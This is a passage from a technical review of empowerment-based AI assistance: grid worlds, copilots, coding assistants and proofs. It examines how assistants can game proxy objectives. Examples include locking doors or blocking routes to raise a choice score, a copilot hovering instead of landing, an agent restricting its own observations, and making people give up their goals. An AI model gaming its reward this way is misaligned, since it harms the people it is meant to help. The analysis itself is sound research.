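Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person. The original reward covers things that don't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets the weight of empowerment. Calculating capacity was too slow for an assistant that learns while someone uses it, so they used a proxy:

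1. From the current state, simulate ten sequences of random actions.
2. Record the state in which each sequence ends.
3. Use the variance of these end states in place of $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$.

The first experiment compared empowerment with goal inference in a grid world. A simulated person tried to walk straight to a goal but was hemmed in by blocks too heavy for them to move. The assistant could move the blocks one cell at a time but could not see the goal. The world was small enough for the assistant to estimate empowerment more directly, as the logarithm of the number of distinct end states in 1,000 sampled trajectories. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

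| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment, counting end states | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Empowerment, variance proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

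Goal inference was the better method when the list of goals was short and correct. Otherwise, the assistant using it sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The simulated person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither of them moved again. A real person might have complained or walked round to the other side, so the experiment probably overstates how often goal inference would fail completely.

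The second test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's commands. It was rewarded for landing at the right site but could not see where the site was, so it had to rely on the player's last 20 commands. Du and colleagues trained one copilot with this reward alone and another with the variance bonus added at a weight of 0.001.

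With simulated pilots, the bonus helped most when the pilot often pressed the wrong button, raising the rate of successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7%. It made almost no difference for a pilot that tended to repeat its last command (38.4% without the bonus, 37.3% with it).

Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, without being told how the two differed. The researchers varied the order of the copilots because players could improve with practice. Participants landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a statistically significant difference ($p < 0.0001$). They also rated the empowerment copilot higher for making parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They reported more control over the craft with it (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of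 questions.

The study shows that the bonus made this copilot more useful to real people, but it is weaker evidence that empowerment was the reason. The person and the copilot flew the same craft, so the variance of its position did not separate the person's influence from the copilot's. Participants' comments suggest that the copilot mainly steadied the craft and somewhat reduced their sideways control. A hand-written rule for stability might have worked as well. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered instead of landing.

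The landing rates are also dated. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people landed at the target 14% of the time alone and 68.2% with a copilot that did not use empowerment. The two studies set up the game differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

### Preserving another agent's choices

The variance proxy needs a simulator in which the assistant can try out actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn by watching. They call the agent it helps the leader, and define three measures of the leader's choice:

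- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might be in after $n$ steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of that future state, $H(S_{t+n} \mid s_t)$, which gives less weight to states the leader rarely reaches.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, $H(\pi_L(a \mid s_t))$. It equals one-step entropic choice if every action leads to a different state.

The helper learns a policy that maximises the discounted sum of one of these measures. In small worlds, it records in a matrix how often each state follows each other state. Applying the matrix $n$ times to the current state gives the probabilities of the leader's future states. The calculation assumes the helper stays where it is for those $n$ steps, because otherwise the helper could raise the score just by moving around.

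Two grid worlds tested whether this helps or hinders the leader. In the first, an apple lay behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. In the second, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage. With a high discount factor and a long horizon, the helper held the door open in the first world and kept clear of the passage in the second. With a high discount factor but a short horizon, it blocked the entrance to the passage to keep the leader out of a place with few choices, which also kept the leader from the apple.

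Assistance via Empowerment was more sensitive to the horizon. Of the horizons from 1 to 12, it opened the door only at 2 to 5 and left the passage clear only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both worlds. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because its score includes some of the helper's own options.

Larger experiments rewarded helpers for increasing the leader's immediate choice. In a foraging game, the leader and a helper had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper trained this way did about as well as one that received the leader's own reward, and much better than one that acted at random. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from pursuers. They protected it better than helpers trained on the leader's reward, perhaps because that reward changed only when a pursuer caught the leader, while the choice score changed at every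 step.

In the final test, which did not involve movement, a helper handed out three types of resource to two consumers, each wanting only two of the types. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the helper acted at random, 8% when it knew their rewards, and 7–8% when it maximised their choice.

All the leaders and consumers were programs. In the foraging and tag games, the researchers also calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy network. A helper working with a person would have to estimate the person's policy from their behaviour, which would add error that these results don't include.

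### Estimating a person's influence from experience

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduced a method called Empowerment via Successor Representations, or ESR, which needs neither a simulator nor a count of states. Its objective is the person's effective empowerment. At each step, the information that their action carries about the future is the average of

$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)},$$

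where $s^+$ is a later state. If the person's action made the later state four times as likely as it would have been on average, the step contributes 2 bits.

ESR estimates this ratio by contrastive learning. Three networks turn their inputs into lists of numbers, called representations. The first, $\phi(s, a^R, a^H)$, represents the current state with both parties' actions. The second, $\phi'(s, a^R)$, leaves out the person's action, and the third, $\psi(s^+)$, represents a later state. Training shows the networks a batch of situations and later states and adjusts them until each situation matches the state that really followed it better than it matches the others. The inner product of two representations then gives the logarithm of how much more likely that later state is than usual, apart from a constant. Subtracting one inner product from the other gives the assistant's reward:

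$$r = \big(\phi(s, a^R, a^H) - \phi'(s, a^R)\big)^{\top} \psi(s^+).$$

The reward is high when knowing what the person did makes it much easier to predict what happened later. The training loop is:

1. Let the person and the assistant act together, and store what happens.
2. Update the three networks on the stored experience.
3. Compute the rewards and use reinforcement learning to improve the assistant's policy.
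4. Repeat with the new policy.

In tests, an assistant that maximised only the immediate reward did far worse than one that also counted future rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9. Counting future rewards gave the assistant a reason to clear a path before the person needed it.

### When does more empowerment mean more reward?

The same paper proves a link between effective empowerment and how well people do at their own goals. Let $\mathcal{J}$ be the person's average reward over all the goals they might have, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then

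$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H, \pi_R)} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}.$$

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The person's reward function is drawn uniformly, so no state is more likely than another to be what they want.
- Every state is reachable from every starting point under some pair of policies.
- The person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. The number $\beta$ says how strongly they favour the better ones, taking the assistant's behaviour into account.
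- The discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, so the horizon is very long.

With $\beta = 5$ and an effective empowerment of 0.25 nats, the person's average reward must be at least 0.27. Quadrupling the empowerment would double this minimum to 0.54. The actual reward could already be above 0.54, so a rise in empowerment doesn't guarantee a rise in reward.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumption about the person's choices. An assistant could swap the effects of two buttons and still keep effective empowerment high. The person in the theorem would know about the swap and press the other button, but someone who hadn't noticed it would get the wrong outcome every time.

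Over a long horizon, mutual information also reflects how well a person's actions predict their future more than how much those actions influence it. In the proof, a single action has almost no effect on where the person ends up in the distant future, but it still predicts that future because both depend on what the person wants. So the assistant could score well simply because the person's actions reveal what they want.

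Ji and colleagues later proved a related result for capacity. In worlds with a finite number of states, and with rewards that favour no direction over another, a state's capacity sets a minimum on how much an agent there can gain by adapting to a new reward. They also showed that in a continuous world, an agent can have unlimited empowerment and almost no ability to adapt, and that when some rewards are more likely than others, a highly empowered state may offer no benefit. People's goals are rarely spread evenly over all possible outcomes, so neither theorem directly covers ordinary assistance.

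### How well did ESR work?

The first tests reused the grid world with blocks and a simulated person. With two blocks, ESR and Assistance via Empowerment eventually reached similar rewards, although ESR learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, ESR did much better, and Assistance via Empowerment did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The other tests used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The "human" was a program trained to imitate recorded play. The table gives average reward in three kitchens. Reward inference estimates the person's reward from their behaviour.

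| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Assistance via Empowerment | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR was the only method that clearly beat a random assistant, by 21%, 40% and 32% in the three kitchens. In one kitchen, it waited for the other cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a second pot was nearly full. An assistant trying to finish dishes quickly would probably have filled the second pot. These scores are good evidence that the method can learn from complex observations, but they are little evidence that it beats goal inference in general, because the reward-inference baseline did no better than the random assistant in two kitchens and much worse in the third.

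### What the substitutes measure

Suppose a lift serves floors 0 and 1 and has a button for each. When broken, it ignores the buttons and stops at a random floor. The table compares capacity with the substitutes.

| Situation | Capacity (bits) | Variance under random actions | Entropic choice (bits) | Immediate choice (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working lift, person uses both floors equally | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
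| Working lift, person always goes to floor 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken lift, person presses both buttons equally | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Broken lift, person always presses 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Repairing the lift always adds one bit of capacity, but it adds one bit of effective empowerment only for someone who uses both floors. The repair doesn't change variance. For the person who always wants floor 1, it lowers entropic choice from one bit to zero, so an assistant that maximised entropic choice would leave that person's lift broken.

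The measures differ under noise because mutual information subtracts $H(S \mid A)$, the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known, while variance and entropic choice do not. Du and colleagues say that their proxy assumes noise that is small and the same everywhere, which rules out the broken lift. Even without noise, variance depends on distance as well as the number of options. Two equally likely places 10 metres apart have a variance of 25, while five equally likely places in a row, one metre apart, have a variance of 2, although the five places offer more bits (2.32 against 1).

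Immediate choice can also mislead when one option is much better than the others. If someone has one excellent route and two equally poor ones, they nearly always take the excellent route, so their score is close to 0. An assistant could raise the score to 1 bit by blocking that route.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that all three lines of research leave the person's goal out of the score. Any of these assistants can therefore favour options that matter to nobody.

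### What the assistant has to observe

Assistance via Empowerment requires knowing which actions are open to the person and simulating their results. Entropic choice needs only a record of where the person has been, which a camera could provide. That is a practical advantage, but without information about actions, the score can't distinguish the person's own movements from being carried about by a lift.

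ESR uses the person's actions, which can be hard to observe. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lists this as one of its main limitations. For example, a household robot might not be able to tell a deliberate gesture from a stretch. ESR also assumes that the assistant and the person observe the same state. If the assistant could restrict what it observes, it might raise its score that way instead of helping. The assistant also learns by trial and error while working with the person, who is exposed to its mistakes.

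Later research eased some of these constraints. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* trained a coding assistant on existing text instead of live interaction and tested it with 18 people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to the usual pairing of one assistant and one user, and found that helping the user could reduce the bystander's influence.

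Goal inference also improved. Earlier assistance games allowed at most about ten possible rewards, whereas *AssistanceZero* handled about $10^{400}$ in a building game similar to Minecraft. Having many possible goals is now a weaker reason to avoid inference than it was in 2020, although the assistant can still go wrong if the true goal is not among those it considers. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) falls between the two approaches. It scores how well people could attain many possible goals without trying to learn which one they have.

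## Does the approach work for language-model assistants?

The approach has worked for short suggestions in a code editor, where people preferred an assistant trained to write only what was predictable. Whether this assistant increased their influence is less certain, because neither its training nor its tests measured influence directly.

### Write the predictable part, then stop

Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot suggest code to continue what a programmer has typed. Accepting a long suggestion can save typing, but it may also commit the programmer to choices they haven't considered yet. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* introduced a method called Empower, which trains a language model to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

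A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Empower uses these probabilities to select training examples from existing text, so it needs no ratings and no live users:

1. Cut a text at a random point.
2. Have a language model calculate how probable each of the following tokens was.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose total negative log-likelihood stays below a threshold $\eta$.
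4. Fine-tune the assistant, meaning train it further, to produce that stretch when it sees the text before the cut.

If $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut and $\hat\pi$ is the language model's probability, the length of the stretch is

$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}.$$

Suppose the next four tokens have the probabilities below and the threshold is 1 bit.

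| Token | Probability | Bits | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 2.28 |

With a threshold of 1 bit, the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and stop. The probability of the whole stretch must stay above one half, and it falls from 0.68 to 0.21 at the fourth token. The researchers used a threshold of 0.32 bits with simulated programmers, which would stop the assistant after the first token, and 4 bits with real people, which would include all four.

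Because the threshold applies to the total, the rule can stop when there is no decision to make and continue past a point where there is one. With a threshold of 1 bit, it stops after 68 tokens that each had a probability of 99%, but it accepts a single token with a probability of 51%.

### From influence to predictability

The argument for the rule applies the entropy bound on effective empowerment to text. Let $\ell^H_{n+1}$ be what the person writes next and $\ell^+$ a later state of the text. Then

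$$I(\ell^H_{n+1}; \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) = H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}) - H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell^+, \ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}).$$

The researchers estimate the entropy on the right from a single example, as $-\log \hat\pi$ of the text the person wrote. They treat text with a low value as text for the assistant to write.

The inequality gives the assistant a reason to write predictable text, but no reason to stop at unpredictable text, where the person's influence could be large or zero. For example, a programmer might be equally likely to call a variable `count` or `total`. That choice has an entropy of 1 bit but doesn't affect what the program does.

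If the outcome is the text itself, the inequality becomes an equality, and a token's influence equals its unpredictability. Readers can see the token in the finished text unless someone deletes it, so the subtracted term is zero. The choice of variable name then counts as a full bit of influence. The corridor agent with a record of its own actions had the same problem. Separating names from real decisions would require an outcome such as the program's behaviour when it runs, which Empower does not measure.

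Predictable text can also matter a lot. If 97% of programmers would write `<` in a certain loop and 3% need `<=`, then `<` adds only 0.04 bits to the total. The assistant will nearly always write it, including for the few people whose programs it breaks. They can reject the suggestion, but only if they notice the error.

Because the estimate uses one example in place of the entropy, it also depends on which branch that programmer took. At a fork where 90% of programmers go one way, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits if the programmer took the common branch and 3.32 if they took the rare one. With a threshold of 1 bit and no earlier tokens to count, the assistant would learn from the training data to write the common branch nine times out of ten and stop the rest of the time.

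The language model also has to stand in for the person. In the experiments, it was the assistant before fine-tuning, and its input included the code written so far but not the problem the code was meant to solve. The model's mistakes do limited harm because they affect only where a training stretch ends, and the words in the stretch always come from the existing text. On average, an inaccurate model overestimates the entropy, so it usually makes the stretches too short.

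### Simulated programmers

In the main simulation, Google's language model Gemma-3-27B-it played the programmer on 554 competitive programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. In each of up to 50 rounds, the assistant suggested code, and the programmer accepted or rejected it and then wrote up to 10 tokens. The researchers repeated the test with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the programmer.

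Language models wrote all the training solutions. The researchers had Gemma attempt 4,138 problems from the contest site Codeforces and kept the failed attempts. For the second test, they used solutions by the Llama model. Each assistant therefore learned from the same model it later assisted, so its task was easier than predicting code from an unfamiliar source.

The baselines test different explanations for any improvement:

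- SFT-10 and SFT-20 fine-tune on the same solutions but always use the next 10 or 20 tokens. Comparing them with Empower isolates the choice of where to stop.
- SFT-RAND uses random lengths from 1 to 30 tokens, to check whether a fixed length was the problem.
- Base is the assistant without fine-tuning, which shows what the whole procedure adds.
- Base-10 and Base-20 limit the untuned assistant's suggestions to 10 or 20 tokens, to test whether shorter suggestions would be enough.

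The table gives the share of problems solved with three assistants and some of the baselines.

| Programmer | Assistant | Empower | SFT-20 | Base-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 15.6% |
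| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |

Empower had the highest success rate in every row. The October 2025 version of the paper reports an average increase of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but its detailed results imply average increases over SFT-20 of only 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. Only the Llama assistant paired with the Llama programmer comes close to 192%. The abstract of the 2026 conference version does not include the figure.

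Even a doubling is a large effect, and the comparison with SFT-20 is good evidence that stopping at the right place matters. The advantage over short suggestions is less consistent. With the Llama programmer and the Qwen3-8B assistant, Empower solved 21.8% of problems and Base-10 solved 19.8%, a difference of about one standard error in either figure.

The researchers also calculated a score that penalises effort. A correct solution scores $0.999^{\,0.1r + 0.5w}$, where $r$ is the number of suggested tokens the programmer read and $w$ the number they wrote, and an incorrect one scores 0. Someone who read 400 tokens and wrote 200 to reach a correct solution would score 0.87. Empower had the highest score on this measure too.

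The simulation favoured cautious assistants because the simulated programmer could not change earlier code. One accepted mistake could therefore ruin a solution, whereas a real programmer would delete the mistake. The study also did not test the programmer working alone, so the results rank the assistants but do not show that any of them was better than no assistant.

### Eighteen people

The researchers then ran a study with 18 people, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the assistant. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems, which involved either a player crossing a grid with lava or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They spent 25 minutes on the problem without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, one trained with Empower and the other Base-20. The order was random, and neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

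| Measure | Empower | Base-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 (78%) | 4 (22%) |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 11 (61%) | 7 (39%) |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for Empower was statistically significant in a one-sided test ($p = 0.015$). A two-sided test would give 0.03. Because there were so few participants, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 52% to 94%. The difference in relevance was not significant ($p = 0.24$).

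The acceptance rate was 31% higher with Empower than with Base-20, though both rates were low. Empower also made 38% fewer suggestions, so participants accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from Base-20. They preferred Empower even though it wrote less of their code, which fits the idea of leaving decisions to the person.

This comparison cannot show that the stopping rule was responsible, because the Empower assistant had been fine-tuned on programming solutions, unlike Base-20, and its suggestions were shorter and less frequent. Comparing Empower with SFT-20 would have isolated the rule, but the researchers chose Base-20 because people in a pilot study tended to like it. The study measured preferences and editing, but not whether participants solved more problems or had more influence over the finished program.

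People may also prefer an assistant that weakens their control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for patterns that could undermine users' autonomy, such as Claude writing a value-laden personal message that the user seems to send word for word. Conversations with more potential for this kind of harm received higher approval ratings. The 18 programmers may still have been right about the tool they were judging, which interrupted them less, but their approval can't replace a measure of empowerment.

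### Do unpredictable words mark real decisions?

Other research has tested more directly whether unpredictable tokens are the ones that matter. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) supports this for language models' written reasoning. Most tokens in that reasoning have low entropy, and the minority with high entropy often determine which line of reasoning the model follows.

*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that entropy alone also picks out false forks. In one case, the model was undecided between "company" and "company's", which mean nearly the same. The researchers therefore replaced each high-entropy token with likely alternatives, had the model write several continuations, and counted the token as a fork only if the final answer changed often enough. In a task on financial reports, the choice between "2023" and "2024" was a real fork.

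For code, one could measure a token's influence on the outcome by replacing the token, completing the program many times and checking whether its behaviour changed. Empower only bounds this influence. Measuring it would take far more computation than reading off a probability. If the procedure tested only high-entropy tokens, as in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, it would also miss important low-entropy ones. Influential tokens may be hard to recognise, since *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found that even a space character could change the rest of a text.

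The most relevant evidence about people comes from *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 30 programmers code written by a language model and highlighted parts that might need attention. Highlighting the least probable tokens was no better than highlighting nothing. Highlighting the tokens that other programmers had tended to edit helped participants work faster and make more targeted changes. In one example, the improbable token was a harmless function name, while the bug was a 1 that should have been −1.

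The researchers built the edit predictions by watching nine people correct the same code, and the predictions covered only the study's three tasks. Finding errors is also a different problem from deciding when to stop writing. But the result suggests that records of people's edits could be a better guide than probability to where people need control.

### Agents that carry out long tasks

The Empower researchers suggest extending their method to agents that take an action automatically when the person would predictably have taken it. This removes a safeguard, because a code suggestion has no effect until the programmer accepts it, while an agent's action may be impossible to undo. If someone approves 98% of the invoices they receive, approving the next one adds only 0.03 bits, however large the payment is, so a designer would need a separate rule for high-stakes actions.

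The data would also be harder to find. In a text editor, the person and the assistant both write text, so old text shows what the person would have done. An agent working alone for hours takes many steps that the person would never have taken, and records of the person's own work may be of little use for predicting where they would want to intervene.

Designers could instead use the agent's own uncertainty to decide when it should get help. *ReDAct* (2026) does this by passing a small model's uncertain decisions to a larger model. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such signals work, using 1,864 attempts at tasks such as using apps and shopping online. The researchers tried each of four kinds of help at every step before the last and let the agent finish each time, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

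Uncertainty was moderately good at identifying attempts that would fail but poor at showing where help would be most useful. For one type of help on the app tasks, the best signal had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of intervening at each step. Intervening at a random step in a successful attempt lowered its score on average.

Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on the uncertainty signals and the measured results of intervening. The monitor raised performance by an average of 7.8 percentage points over agents left alone, so the signals were useful once the researchers knew what each intervention had led to. None of the four kinds of help involved a person, so the study doesn't show when an agent should return a decision to its user. It does suggest that a fixed probability threshold would be a poor way to decide when to do so.

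Designers could make empowerment part of a chat assistant's preference model, which scores responses during training. *Who's in Charge?* calls for this because ratings of immediate satisfaction may miss longer-term effects on the user. The proposal still needs a measure of empowerment that works in conversation. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores assistants on six behaviours related to human agency and found low-to-moderate support for agency overall. Its scores come from language models that rate responses to simulated users, so they don't measure how much influence a person has. Song and colleagues estimate the agent's influence from text, but not the user's.

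An assistant could also write a formal model of the situation and calculate the person's influence from it. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn descriptions of simple games into formal models with explicit players, actions and consequences. Of 135 attempts, 134 passed a strict check that the formal model ran and was consistent, but only 28 of these exactly matched the researchers' version. The average structural match was 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some mismatches may be harmless, since the score can fall when a formal model divides a situation into finer steps. But the most common error was added structure, and an invented action could make a person appear to have a choice that doesn't exist.

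## Can a person gain empowerment and lose the ability to get what they want?

Empowerment measures how many outcomes a person can choose between, whether or not they care about any of them. An assistant can therefore raise a person's empowerment while putting everything they want out of reach, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved in November 2026.

### Seven toggles and four rooms

Suppose a person in a hall wants to enter one of four rooms. A board on the wall has seven on/off toggles, which have nothing to do with any of the four goals. At each step, the person can try to enter a room, flip one toggle or wait. Once in a room, they stay there. A robot that doesn't know which room they want has two possible policies. It can switch the board on and lock the doors, or switch the board off and unlock the doors.

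Nothing in this world is random, so the person's empowerment over three steps is the logarithm of the number of different histories they can produce:

1. With the board on, eight things can happen at each step. One of the seven toggles flips, or nothing changes, since trying a locked door has the same effect as waiting. Three steps allow $8^3 = 512$ histories, which is 9 bits.
2. With the doors unlocked, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or never enter one. That makes $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ histories, or about 3.70 bits.
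3. A robot that maximises capacity compares the two scores and locks the doors. The person now has no chance of reaching any of their goals. With the doors unlocked, they would have reached the right room in one step.

For $N$ goals, $m$ toggles and $T$ steps, the board wins by

$$T\log_2(m+1) - \log_2(NT+1) \text{ bits}.$$

The table shows how this margin grows when there are four goals.

| Toggles | Steps | Board on (bits) | Doors unlocked (bits) | Margin (bits) |
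|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 9.00 | 3.70 | 5.30 |
| 15 | 3 | 12.00 | 3.70 | 8.30 |
| 127 | 3 | 21.00 | 3.70 | 17.30 |
| 7 | 10 | 30.00 | 5.36 | 24.64 |

Adding toggles doesn't raise the score for unlocked doors, so the margin has no upper limit. The problem also arises on a small board, since over three steps two toggles are enough to make the robot lock the doors ($3^3 = 27$, which is more than 13).

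The 2005 definition, which counts only the final state, gives the same ranking. In three steps, the person can set the board to any of 64 patterns, which is 6 bits. With the doors unlocked, they can end in the hall or one of four rooms, which is 2.32 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that real environments resemble the board, because people's goals are few and coarse compared with everything they could affect. Someone may care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust lies. Software also has many details that don't matter to its users. Trendafilov, Polani and Murray-Smith (2015) suggested using empowerment to optimise human–computer interfaces, but without further constraints, a designer could raise the empowerment score by adding settings that nobody needs.

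Capacity and success can also diverge in environments without a toggle board. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal. Even there, the rank correlation between a state's capacity and the average chance of reaching a goal from it was only 0.58, so the two measures ranked a pair of states in the same order about 79% of the time.

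### Getting the wrong thing reliably

The second construction concerns the mutual information between a person's goal and what happens. In this example, the user of a powered wheelchair wants to go to the kitchen or the garden, with equal probability. The chair goes to the requested place 90% of the time and otherwise doesn't move. When it moves, its destination shows which place the user wanted. When it doesn't, one bit of uncertainty about the goal remains. The mutual information is therefore $1 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.9$ bits.

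Suppose someone rewires the chair so that a request for the garden leads to the kitchen and a request for the kitchen leads to the garden. An observer who knows about the rewiring can still infer the user's goal whenever the chair moves, so the mutual information is still 0.9 bits. But the user's success rate falls from 90% to zero.

The same thing happens with any number of equally likely goals. Let $p_g$ be the probability distribution over what happens when the person pursues goal $g$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these distributions. Then

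$$I(G;\xi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_g D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_g \,\|\, \bar p),$$

where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the history that follows. Rewiring changes which goal goes with which distribution, but the sum still has the same terms in a different order. Success depends on the pairing. If pursuing one goal never achieves another by accident, the success rate is zero for every goal that the rewiring moves. It follows that no amount of mutual information between goals and outcomes can guarantee any success at all.

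The score can be higher for an assistant that avoids what the person wants than for one that ignores them. Suppose there are four equally likely goals. An assistant that ignores the person and delivers one of the four outcomes at random is right 25% of the time and scores 0 bits. An assistant that picks at random from the three unwanted outcomes is never right, but it scores $\log_2 4 - \log_2 3 = 0.42$ bits, because each outcome rules out one goal.

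The theorem assumes that the person keeps behaving as before. A wheelchair user who noticed the swap could ask for the kitchen to reach the garden, just as some participants in *First Contact* coped with reversed mouse controls. That works if the swap is consistent and the first mistake does little harm.

### Which objectives does this affect?

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say their toggle-board result applies to assistance methods that leave out the person's goals, whenever there are more things to control than candidate goals. But their proof is for capacity, and the substitutes researchers use in practice don't all fail in the same way. The table assumes that the four goals are equally likely and that the person keeps trying to enter the room they want, even when it is locked.

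| Objective | Policy with the higher score | Does swapping the outcomes change the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Board on | No |
| Variance under random actions | Depends on how the state is recorded | No |
| Entropic choice | Doors unlocked | No |
| Immediate choice | Equal | No |
| Effective empowerment | Doors unlocked | No |
| Probability of success | Doors unlocked | Yes |

Effective empowerment favours unlocked doors here because the person never touches the toggles. If they gave up on the doors and started flipping toggles at random, the board would again score up to 9 bits. An assistant trained on this reward could therefore earn more of it by making people give up on what they want and turn to something else.

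Measures of success avoid both problems because they compare what happened with the goal the person was pursuing. Goal-attainment capability is the probability, possibly discounted for delay, that a person would reach a given goal if they pursued it. For each of the four rooms, it is 0 with the board on and 1 with the doors unlocked. For each of the wheelchair's destinations, it is 0.9 with the correct wiring and 0 with the swapped wiring. To calculate it, an assistant needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would pursue them, neither of which is needed to calculate empowerment.

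### Finishing a task uses up options

An assistant that correctly identifies the options that matter may still try to stop the person from using them. In the hall with unlocked doors, the person has 3.70 bits of empowerment before they choose a room and none afterwards, because they can't leave the room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the two policies only from the starting position. An assistant that also scored later states would prefer the person to stay in the hall.

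Empowerment can conflict with what a person wants because many goals involve giving up options, such as spending savings on a house or boarding an overnight train. This is the commitment problem. It appeared in an experiment when Du and colleagues trained a Lunar Lander copilot and gave empowerment too much weight. The copilot hovered, since a craft in the air can still go to many places and landing ends the flight.

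Even a small weight can cause this, because the copilot receives the bonus at every step. If hovering earns one unit of empowerment per step and the discount factor is 0.99, hovering indefinitely earns a discounted total of 100 units. Any weight above 0.1 then makes hovering worth more than an immediate landing reward of 10. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and got the best results at 0.001.

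### Longer horizons, chosen sensors and goal inference

One reply is that the copilot hovers only because its planning horizon is too short. If the craft had limited fuel and the copilot looked far enough ahead, it would predict that hovering leads to a crash and that landing preserves the pilot's later options. A longer horizon also helps with commitments that people can reverse. In the five-cell corridor, an assistant with a two-step horizon would prefer someone to stay at the centre, but one with a four-step horizon would have no reason to keep them from sitting in cell 1.

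But if a door locked behind them in cell 1, their empowerment there would be zero at any horizon. A long horizon may also make an assistant too protective of resources, since money spent on dinner tonight could have paid for something else in ten years. Lengthening the horizon makes the toggle problem worse too. With seven toggles and four goals, going from three steps to ten raises the board's advantage from 5.30 bits to 24.64.

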